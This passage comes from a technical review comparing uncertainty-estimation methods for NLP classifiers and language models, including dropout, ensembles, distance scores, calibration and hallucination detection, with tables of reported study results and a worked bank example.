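The most striking number in the 2022 comparison is an accuracy of 96.0 percent on MRPC, up from 88.4 percent, after dropout rejected the 20 percent of sentence pairs with the highest uncertainty. This is the accuracy of the model and human experts together. The calculation assumes that people label every rejected pair correctly. If a is the accuracy on the released 80 percent, then

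0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × a = 0.960

so a = 0.95. The table converts the other results in the same way. Its distance score is a variant of the plain Mahalanobis distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed it with spectral normalization in the classification head, on a model trained with a penalty that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

| Score used to reject 20 percent | Accuracy with people | Accuracy of the released answers |
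|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalization | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Softmax response | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Random choice | 90.7% | 88.4% |

Even passing a random fifth of the pairs to people would raise the combined accuracy by 2.3 points. If the people were right only 95 percent of the time, the combined accuracy of 96.0 percent would fall to 95.0. The last column is the relevant one for a bank that withholds rejected answers, while a bank that passes them to staff needs the middle column and an estimate of how often the staff are wrong.

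Dropout beat softmax response by 1.3 points, but the dropout model had also been trained with the penalty on confident errors and the baseline had not, so the lead is not due to dropout alone. The ranking of the methods also depends on the share of pairs rejected. With 40 percent rejected, the normalized distance reached a combined accuracy of 98.5 percent and the ensemble 98.2 percent, so 97.5 and 97.0 percent of their released answers, respectively, were right.

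### Calibration gives a different winner

Also in 2022, Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles and a Bayesian last layer on five encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used three tasks, each with a familiar and a shifted test set. For sentiment, the data shifted from film reviews to restaurant reviews. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the data shifted from MNLI to SNLI. For choosing the most reasonable continuation of a sentence, the shifted set contained continuations designed to fool models. The team ran each experiment with six seeds, using ten dropout passes and five ensemble members.

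Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by dropout and then ensembles. The Bayesian last layer increased ECE. The reductions were larger on the shifted sets, where all five encoders were initially less well calibrated. These results differ from those of Ovadia and colleagues' newsgroup experiment, in which temperature scaling did little for unseen topics and the ensemble did best. But none of the model's labels was right for the texts in that experiment, whereas the labels still applied in Xiao and colleagues' test sets.

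Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensembles performed worse than in earlier work because all members started from the same pretrained checkpoint. If five members all give an answer a probability of 0.98, their average is also 0.98, so averaging does not reduce any overconfidence. Temperature scaling can lower that confidence directly.

Temperature scaling does not change how two-class predictions rank by confidence, so the result is weak evidence about which answers a gate would release. The ensembles, by contrast, lowered the prediction error rate. On the hardest shifted set, which has misleading continuations, dropout also corrected some answers but usually made the model overconfident and raised the ECE.

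The choice of encoder also affected the results. ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE across the tasks, and its confidence scores best separated wrong predictions from correct ones. Large encoders were usually slightly less well calibrated than their base versions on familiar texts but better calibrated on shifted ones. A bank with enough compute for several passes through a small encoder might therefore first try one pass through a larger or better one.

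### Recognizing a shift but missing the errors

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, separately measured how well an uncertainty score distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar texts and how well it ranks texts by the model's loss. They measured the second with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation.

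They trained LSTMs from random weights and also fine-tuned BERT models, using English requests, Danish news and Finnish sentences. The Danish task was to find names, and the unfamiliar texts were tweets. The table gives the Danish results for four models, with τ computed over single tokens.

| Model | AUROC for tweets | τ with loss, news | τ with loss, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
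| LSTM ensemble | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| BERT trained for DDU | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The BERT models detected the tweets far better than the LSTMs did, but within the tweets their uncertainty was much less useful for identifying wrong labels. A gate that used their scores would detect tweets but be less reliable at selecting which answers to release. The Finnish data show the same drop in usefulness, though it is smaller and also affects the LSTMs. The Danish test set had only 109 tweets.

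More training data weakened the link between uncertainty and loss. On the Danish tweets, uncertainty followed loss most closely in the models trained on the fewest sentences. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes a model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty, a form of feature collapse.

On the English requests, where the unfamiliar texts were those outside the known intents, an ensemble of LSTMs had the highest AUROC at 0.92. A single LSTM and the BERT model trained for DDU both reached 0.88, and BERT with dropout reached 0.80. But the dropout model classified only 45 percent of familiar requests correctly, against about 80 percent for the others. Its training had probably failed, so its low AUROC is weak evidence against dropout.

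The study doesn't show whether ensembles beat dropout on a modern encoder, because it had no ensemble of BERT models. For each model, it also reports whichever of several uncertainty scores did best on the test set. For the models trained for DDU, the best score was the highest class probability, not the density score DDU was designed to provide.

Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) found that dropout underestimates uncertainty on unseen classes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, had a similar result with small convolutional networks on news topics and sentiment, where the entropy of the predictions detected new classes better than the Bayesian scores did. This suggests that anyone already using dropout should test the entropy of the averaged prediction before relying on disagreement between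 the dropout samples alone.

### Sentence difficulty in several languages

In 2026, Khallaf and Sharoff tested newer and older scores on a task where topic gives little help. They trained multilingual BERT to classify sentences as simple or complex, using texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They then applied the model to encyclopedia entries for children and adults and to Spanish news. Some of these texts were in languages absent from the training data. The average F1 over the two classes fell from 0.83 on familiar texts to 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on the news.

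They also measured how long each score takes on one graphics card:

| Score | Seconds per fold |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 1.34 |
| Isolation forest | 1.35 |
| Softmax response or entropy | 1.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.78 |
| MC dropout, 20 passes | 21.12 |

Both outlier detectors need an embedding from the encoder but took less time than softmax response, so their times probably exclude the encoder pass. Dropout took about 13 times as long as softmax response, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues measured a ratio of about 19. Khallaf and Sharoff did not time an ensemble, but five passes at 1.6 seconds each would take 8 seconds. An ensemble of five may therefore run faster than 20 dropout passes, although it requires five training runs.

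On familiar texts in Arabic, English and Russian, isolation forest and Mahalanobis distance were better than softmax response and dropout at ranking wrong labels above right ones. These are the AUROCs for wrong labels:

| Score | Arabic | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MC dropout, averaged probability | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
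| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The standard deviations across the folds were between 0.05 and 0.14, so most of these differences are uncertain. Khallaf and Sharoff conclude from the scores on nine measures that Mahalanobis distance is "the most reliable and consistent choice" overall. Their abstract, however, recommends MC dropout for its strong performance across all languages.

The two statements come from different experiments. The preference for Mahalanobis distance is based on the familiar texts. The evidence for dropout is strongest on the shifted texts, where Khallaf and Sharoff measured how much F1 improves when the classifier withholds its most uncertain predictions. The table shows the change in F1, in points, after withholding the most uncertain 5 percent.

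| Test texts | Softmax response | MC dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, familiar | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| English, familiar | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| French, familiar | +2.1 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Russian, familiar | +1.7 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| French encyclopedias | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Spanish news | −1.8 | +0.7 | −1.6 |

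On familiar texts, no method is clearly best, and softmax response does as well as the others in a fraction of dropout's running time. On the shifted texts, dropout always has the largest gain of the three. The French encyclopedia result is the most dependable because it comes from about 82,000 texts and has a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The Spanish news set has only 334 sentences, and dropout's standard deviation there is 2.5 points. Among the remaining scores, the local outlier factor does best on the Spanish encyclopedias, with a gain of 1.7 points, but it lowers F1 on the Catalan ones.

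A negative number means the gate withheld too many correct answers. On the Spanish news, only 15 percent of the predictions that softmax response withheld were wrong, although the classifier was wrong on roughly a third of all sentences, so withholding sentences at random would have been better. With dropout, 53 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong.

### What the metrics say about one another

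Khallaf and Sharoff also tested how closely the measures agree by computing Kendall's τ between pairs of them in each of the five training languages.

| Pair of measures | Lowest τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and rescaled risk-coverage area | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| AUROC and F1 after withholding 5 percent | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| AUROC and ECE | −0.17 | 0.00 |
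| Rescaled risk-coverage area and ECE | −0.19 | 0.03 |

The τ between AUROC and ECE is close to zero, so ECE gave almost no information about how well the scores ranked errors. If well-calibrated scores also ranked errors well, τ would be strongly negative, because a lower ECE means better calibration.

AUROC predicted the rescaled risk-coverage area fairly well, since both depend on the whole ranking. But it was a poor predictor of F1 after withholding 5 percent of the texts, with a τ of only 0.01 in English. At that threshold, all that matters is which texts rank among the most uncertain 5 percent, and two scores with the same AUROC can put quite different texts there. A bank that can pass 5 percent of its messages to staff should therefore compare methods at that threshold.

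The ECE of a distance is even harder to interpret, because it partly measures the rescaling that turns the distance into a confidence. In Arabic, for example, the local outlier factor had the lowest ECE (0.11) but also the lowest AUROC (0.58).

In English, a score that combines Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence had one of the highest AUROCs, 0.73, but the worst ECE, 0.39. The method ranks the test texts by each of its two parts and combines the ranks, so its values average about 0.5 regardless of how good the classifier is. The recall figures for English imply an accuracy of about 89 percent, so the average confidence is about 39 points too low, which matches the ECE. This ECE results from using ranks and doesn't measure the quality of the score. Platt scaling or isotonic regression on labelled examples would have removed most of it.

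Khallaf and Sharoff seem to interpret one measure in the wrong direction. They describe the unscaled risk-coverage area as better when lower, and report 0.88 for softmax response in Arabic. With an error rate of about 17 percent, even the worst possible ranking, which puts every error first, would have an area of only about 0.47. The reported values look more like areas under an accuracy curve, for which higher is better. Isolation forest has the lowest value, 0.72, so the credit it receives on this measure is doubtful.

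### Medical texts

The 2025 study of medical texts by Vazhentsev and colleagues shows how much one method's performance can vary between tasks. They used encoders trained for medical language or long documents to predict in-hospital deaths and outpatient diagnoses, and to assign any number of the 50 most common diagnosis codes to a patient's record. They measured ranking quality over the first half of the rejection curve, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

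| Score | Deaths in hospital | Outpatient diagnoses | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| MC dropout, averaged probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| MC dropout, variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

Dropout was the best single method for the first two tasks and worse than random for the third. Mahalanobis distance was useless for the outpatient diagnoses but the best single method for the codes. Scores that combine a distance with softmax confidence were best or close to best on all three tasks.

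The negative results for dropout may be related to how a record with several codes gets one uncertainty score. Vazhentsev and colleagues judged this task by F1, which rewards correctly assigned codes. Dropout has more uncertain decisions to count in a record with many codes, but such a record may also contain many correct assignments, and withholding it would then lower F1. They do not test this explanation.

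Withholding individual codes instead of whole records raised accuracy considerably at every rejection rate. F1 improved when the gate withheld up to about 10 percent of the codes, then dropped sharply beyond that. The probabilities for individual codes were poorly calibrated, so a single threshold for all codes discarded too many correct assignments of some of them.

Five smaller datasets on depression and anxiety add little to the comparison, because scores vary so much between runs that which method does best on each dataset is largely a matter of luck. On social media posts about depression, softmax response scored 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the best method scored 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.20. On one anxiety dataset, softmax response scored −0.29, which is worse than random, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.11.

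### Why the rankings differ

The last column of this table leaves out scores that combine several methods.

| Study | Task | Shift | Measure | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2022 | paraphrases, sentiment, grammar | none | risk-coverage area | ensemble, dropout and distance about equal |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2022 | names | none | risk-coverage area | ensemble |
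| Xiao and colleagues | sentiment, inference, continuations | none, and new domains | ECE | temperature scaling |
| Ulmer and colleagues | English requests | unknown intents | AUROC for unfamiliar texts | LSTM ensemble |
| Ulmer and colleagues | Danish names | news to tweets | AUROC for unfamiliar texts | BERT models |
| Ulmer and colleagues | Danish names | news to tweets | τ between uncertainty and loss | LSTMs |
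| Khallaf and Sharoff | sentence difficulty | none | AUROC for wrong labels | isolation forest or Mahalanobis distance |
| Khallaf and Sharoff | sentence difficulty | new domains and languages | F1 after withholding 5 percent | dropout on most sets |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2025 | deaths, outpatient diagnoses | none stated | rescaled risk-coverage area | dropout |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2025 | diagnosis codes | none stated | area under the F1 curve | Mahalanobis distance |

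Some of these results do not conflict, because ECE and the risk-coverage curve measure different properties. The ensembles also differ, since Ulmer and colleagues' LSTMs started from separate random weights, whereas the ensemble members in Xiao and colleagues' study started from the same checkpoint.

The source of the errors probably explains much of the rest. A method's AUROC for wrong labels is an average over all the errors, so it depends on how many of them come from ambiguity and how many from unfamiliar texts. In the bank example, softmax response has an AUROC of 0.80 for errors on ordinary messages and about 0.59 for recipes like U, if every recipe counts as an error. Mahalanobis distance has 0.47 and practically 1. If a share w of the errors comes from recipes, the two methods are equal when

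0.80(1 − w) + 0.59w = 0.47(1 − w) + w

which gives w ≈ 0.45. Below that share, softmax response ranks the errors better, and above it the distance does. Two studies could therefore use the same encoder and the same scores and still reach opposite conclusions because their test sets contain different mixtures of errors.

Training decisions can also affect the results. In their 2022 comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the training settings for text classification by accuracy, but the most accurate settings may not give the best uncertainty scores. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that addresses this by saving a separate copy of the model at its best point for each of several measures. Its two main benchmarks are on images, so they do not show how much the choice of measure matters for text. It could matter a good deal for distance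 scores, since Uppaal and colleagues found that extra epochs on film reviews barely changed accuracy but made unfamiliar texts harder to detect.

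## Comparisons on generated text

A classifier can be wrong only by choosing the wrong label from a fixed list. If the bank's model writes replies to customers instead, it can produce almost any text, and several replies may be equally good. This affects how to compute an uncertainty score and makes it harder to decide which outputs are errors.

### Many tokens and many good answers

A text-generating model gives a reply y of T tokens to a message x the probability

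p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

One minus this sequence probability is the closest equivalent of softmax response, but it gives longer replies higher uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.60 for a 10-token reply and 0.08 for a 50-token reply. Perplexity is 1.05 for both because it averages over tokens.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a reply, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the model gives a probability of only 0.2 to the refund amount in a 20-token reply and 0.99 to each of the other 19 tokens. The reply's perplexity is 1.09. A reply in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11, so the reply with the guessed amount looks slightly more reliable.

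Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. If a customer asks when a new card will arrive, the model might give 0.3 each to "in three days", "it takes three days" and "three days from now", and 0.1 to "in three weeks". The entropy over these texts is 1.90 bits, although the model gives 0.9 to a single meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy, which here would be 0.47 bits.

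Disagreement between ensemble members can also reflect a difference in wording alone. If one member begins its reply with "in" and the other with "it", each with a probability of 0.99, their mutual information at that token is 0.92 bits, even if both replies give the same answer of three days.

Distance scores need other changes because generated text involves two embeddings, one for the input and one for the output, and has no classes from which to compute centres.

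### Detecting unfamiliar articles and sentences

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned the summarization model PEGASUS on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They embedded each article by averaging the encoder's token vectors, and each summary by averaging the decoder's. They then fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training articles and another to those of the human-written summaries. To compute relative Mahalanobis distance, they took the distance to one of these Gaussians and subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian, which they fitted to general web text for inputs and to the model's own summaries of that text for outputs.

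The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing other sources from BBC articles. The first two sources are near shifts and the last two are far shifts.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
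| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was on average more confident about them than about BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be very probable token by token, which may explain part of the misplaced confidence. The sentence is also very different from a real summary, so a distance computed on the output can detect it.

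Hofmann and colleagues later found the output distance less dependable. With the same kind of model and training set, Mahalanobis distance on the outputs had an AUROC of only 0.627 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reference data may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues measured distances from human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues used the embeddings that the decoder produces for the training articles. If the model sometimes writes stock sentences for BBC articles too, the reference data would include them and they would count as familiar. Replacing the average over tokens with attention pooling raised the AUROC to 0.935.

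Translation was harder. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model and tested it on nine other sets of sentences. Perplexity had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66 on these sets. Relative distance on the input scored 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them best, scoring 0.78 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, against 0.67 for held-out sentences. A gate that released these translations would therefore have done little harm.

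Attention pooling helped much less here than with summaries. With it, Hofmann and colleagues' detector still accepted 70 percent of unfamiliar sentences, down from 77 percent.

### Choosing which texts to release

To test whether these scores also predict quality, Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. They measured translation quality with BLEURT. The table shows Kendall's τ between low uncertainty and high quality, first for familiar inputs only and then for all sources together. The combined score adds each text's percentile ranks on perplexity and distance.

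| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among BBC articles, which were familiar to the model, the distance had almost no relation to summary quality. Its τ of 0.385 across all sources must therefore come largely from differences between the sources. Raters gave the summaries of BBC articles an average of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for chat dialogues. The distance is thus mainly useful for identifying sources that the model summarizes badly.

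Perplexity has the opposite weakness, since its τ fell to 0.068 within the chat dialogues. This explains why the two work better together. It also limits how far the result applies to a gate, because three quarters of the rated summaries came from outside the BBC. If only 2 percent of a bank's messages were unfamiliar, the distance would add much less. The bank would also need a fixed set of reference texts for the percentile ranks, because otherwise a message's score would depend on what else arrived that day.

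Relative distance is a more promising score for a gate than the classifier that best detected unfamiliar articles. Ren and colleagues trained that classifier, a logistic regression, to separate BBC embeddings from those of web text. On outputs, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.958 for relative distance. But it gave news from other publishers much the same scores as chat dialogues, while relative distance placed that news between BBC articles and dialogues. A gate should withhold summaries of dialogues first, because readers liked the CNN and Daily Mail summaries almost as much as the BBC ones.

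For translations, relative distance alone beat perplexity only when the gate withheld more than 65 percent of the outputs. Few businesses could accept that.

### Dropout and ensembles

With dropout or an ensemble, the members can each generate their own text, or they can all score the same text. In the second case, the system averages the members' probabilities for each next token, which is how Ou and colleagues define an ensemble for language models.

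In the summarization experiment, Ren and colleagues generated a separate summary with each dropout pass and averaged the perplexities. The average performed better than a single pass on every source, but its AUROC remained at chance level for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Doubling the number of passes from five to ten raised that AUROC only from 0.496 to 0.497.

*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) compared density scores with deep ensembles on translation, summarization and question answering, using the encoder-decoder models T5 and BART. The density scores often detected unfamiliar inputs better than the ensembles did and required far less computation.

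Ensembles and dropout can still help with the other task, withholding poor outputs. *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) tested methods including dropout, deep ensembles and SNGP on three summarization datasets. The methods generally improved both the summaries and the choice of which to withhold, but dropout and deep ensembles failed in some settings.

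Results for program code are similarly mixed. *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested probabilistic methods, including dropout and ensembles, on CodeLlama, a language model for code, under three kinds of shift in the code. The methods generally improved calibration and error detection. As in text classification, how the methods compared depended on which of these the researchers measured. The more effective methods tended to require more computation.

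### From whole answers to single tokens

Density scores did poorly when researchers first used them to find the errors of large language models. In 2024, Vashurin and colleagues found in a benchmark that they did much worse than trivial baselines such as sequence probability. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues confirmed this in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), using two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On most datasets, distances between averaged embeddings scored close to zero or below.

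One reason is that it is unclear what should count as familiar to such a model. Its pretraining data are usually secret and too large to process, and the model may answer badly even on topics the data cover. Distance from a particular task's training questions is also little help in judging whether an answer is right, since right and wrong answers to similar questions can have similar embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of an answer's tokens makes errors even harder to detect. If one wrong token in a 50-token answer lies 10 units from the centre and the rest lie at the centre, the average is only 0.2 units from the centre.

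Vazhentsev and colleagues changed both the reference data and the unit of measurement:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and score each answer automatically against a reference.
2. Keep the token embeddings from the good answers only. At every layer, compute their centre and covariance matrix.
3. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
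4. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, and fit a linear regression that predicts the quality of the answer. One version adds the sequence probability as another input.

Because the distance is squared, averaging the embeddings before measuring the distance gives a different result from averaging the tokens' distances. In the example above, with a variance of 1 in that direction, the averaged embedding has a squared distance of 0.04, while the tokens' squared distances average 100 / 50 = 2. Choosing good answers instead of using all answers raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

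The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. TriviaQA has short factual questions, MedQUAD has medical questions with long answers, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions. The last two columns are for news summaries. The "network on embeddings" is SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a small neural network to predict truthfulness from the embeddings without computing distances.

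| Score | TriviaQA | MedQUAD | GSM8K | MMLU | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Network on embeddings | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Regression on relative distances | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Regression with sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

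The combined regression was clearly the best of these on MMLU, where distance and probability seem to capture different errors. The distances added almost nothing to sequence probability on TriviaQA and were useless on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

Unlike the density scores in earlier sections, the regression also learns from labelled errors. It uses them to weight distances that measure how much an answer differs from previous correct answers. Kamath and colleagues' error predictor for BERT worked in a similar way, though with other inputs. Because some of the gain comes from these labels, the fairer comparison is with the network on embeddings, which has labels but no distances. That network nearly equalled the distance regression on GSM8K and beat it on TriviaQA.

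A method that learns from labelled errors may fail on new kinds of question. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on all datasets except one and testing on that one. The combined regression's score fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from 0.82 to 0.68 on MMLU. Sequence probability needs no training, and its score on TruthfulQA stayed at 0.28.

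A hybrid rule that combines the regression's score with sequence probability held up better, at 0.28 and 0.77. The 0.77, on MMLU, is higher than the 0.61 the rule reached after training on MMLU itself. More relevant training data should not normally lower the score, so small differences between these versions deserve little weight.

Computing the distances adds 5 to 8 percent to the time needed to generate an answer, compared with at least 315 percent for methods that sample several answers. On most datasets, 200 to 500 labelled answers gave nearly the full benefit. A bank that already checks some replies by hand could collect that many, but it would have to repeat the work for each new model because the embeddings would change.

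### Distance from the decision boundary

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid both labels and training data. They treat each token as a classification, with the vocabulary as the classes, and adapt two detectors from image classification. One measures how far the embedding z is from the point where the model would prefer another token. If ĉ is the preferred token, c is an alternative, and w and b are the weights and biases of the output layer, this distance is approximately

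D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The score divides D by ‖z − μ‖, where μ is the average training embedding, then averages the result over the k most probable alternatives and then over the answer's tokens. Since nobody can compute μ for a large language model, Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. For a model without biases, that point is the origin. The second detector uses the angle between z − μ and the weights of the preferred token.

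Dividing by ‖z − μ‖ makes the score sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. In the bank example, the boundary is the line z₁ = 0 and μ is the origin. The complaint P and the soup recipe U both lie 1 unit from the boundary, but their embeddings have lengths of 1 and 3.16, so their scores are 1 and 0.32. Only about 6 percent of ordinary messages score below 0.32. Unlike softmax response, the score separates the recipe from the complaint. However, it doesn't measure density, so a region full of training texts could get the same low score.

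Liu and colleagues tested the scores on questions that require several steps of reasoning. These are AUROCs for wrong answers:

| Score | Llama 3B: common sense | Llama 3B: GSM8K | Qwen 7B: common sense | Qwen 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.668 |
| Contradictions between 3 samples | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
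| Angle to the preferred token | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Distance from the boundary | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

The gains over perplexity are consistent, and generation takes only about 2 percent longer. The methods that compare answers had only three samples to work with, so the table may understate their performance. On a third dataset, of algebra questions, the boundary distance led by 3 to 4 points, but the dataset has only 254 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 3 points.

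When Liu and colleagues computed μ from real training questions for the common-sense task, the angle score's AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, which also suggests that these detectors don't work by measuring closeness to the training data. Their advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are a few tokens long, so there are few scores to average.

### Agreement among sampled answers

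In the broadest recent comparison, from June 2026, Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. They used TriviaQA, GSM8K and the HumanEval programming problems. Each model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. Deg and EigV, which take a different approach by comparing several sampled answers, did best overall across seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage.

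Deg and EigV both start from a table of similarities between every pair of sampled answers. Deg is one minus the average similarity. Suppose the bank's model answers the question about the card five times, and four answers say three days and one says three weeks. If similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, 17 of the 25 entries are 1 (each answer also matches itself), so Deg is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32. EigV uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same table and roughly equals the number of distinct meanings.

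These methods need only the text of the answers, so they also work with closed commercial models. Like an ensemble whose members share a checkpoint, they can fail to detect an error that all the answers repeat. If all five answers give the same wrong date, Deg is 0, which indicates no uncertainty.

The performance of the 21 methods also depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. This fits the results of Vazhentsev and colleagues, where Deg had the highest score on TriviaQA (0.71) but scored only 0.36 on GSM8K, compared with 0.64 for the combined regression. The regression was trained on labelled answers from the dataset it was tested on, while Deg doesn't use labelled answers.

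Ou and colleagues also found that larger models get lower uncertainty estimates. This may be because larger models make fewer errors, and it doesn't show that their estimates better separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors of the automated judges

Most of these comparisons use a program to decide which answers are correct. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge. Only 14 of the 61 checked it against human judgement. The most common judge was another language model, followed by measures of word overlap with a reference answer.

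Word overlap can be a misleading measure of summary quality. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the overlap score fell from 0.47 for BBC summaries to 0.23 for CNN and Daily Mail, about as low as the 0.21 for chat dialogues. Human raters scored the CNN and Daily Mail summaries only slightly lower than the BBC ones, but the dialogue summaries much lower. The CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries are several sentences long, so a good one-sentence summary has little overlap with them.

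Ilia and Aziz collected human judgements of answers from four small models to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a set that includes ambiguous questions. They then computed the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores, once with the human labels and once with each automated judge. Simple label noise would already matter. Suppose that a judge's errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, that a share a of the answers it accepts are really correct, and that a share b of those it rejects are really wrong. Then

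measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

With a = b = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84, and a true AUROC of 0.67 falls to 0.64. Higher AUROCs fall more, but their order stays the same.

The judges' actual errors also changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, the best score under human labels was the rate at which other sampled answers did not contradict the given one, with an AUROC of 0.82. Entropy was the worst, at 0.67. Under labels from the least accurate judges, the non-contradiction rate averaged 0.71 and entropy averaged 0.96. Errors unrelated to a score can't raise its AUROC like this, so the judges' errors must have been related to entropy.

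Answer length probably links judges' mistakes to uncertainty scores, since a 2025 study by Santilli and colleagues found that it biases both. For example, a judge that requires an exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it is written as a full sentence. Longer answers also tend to have higher entropy, so entropy would seem to predict errors even when the answers marked wrong are correct.

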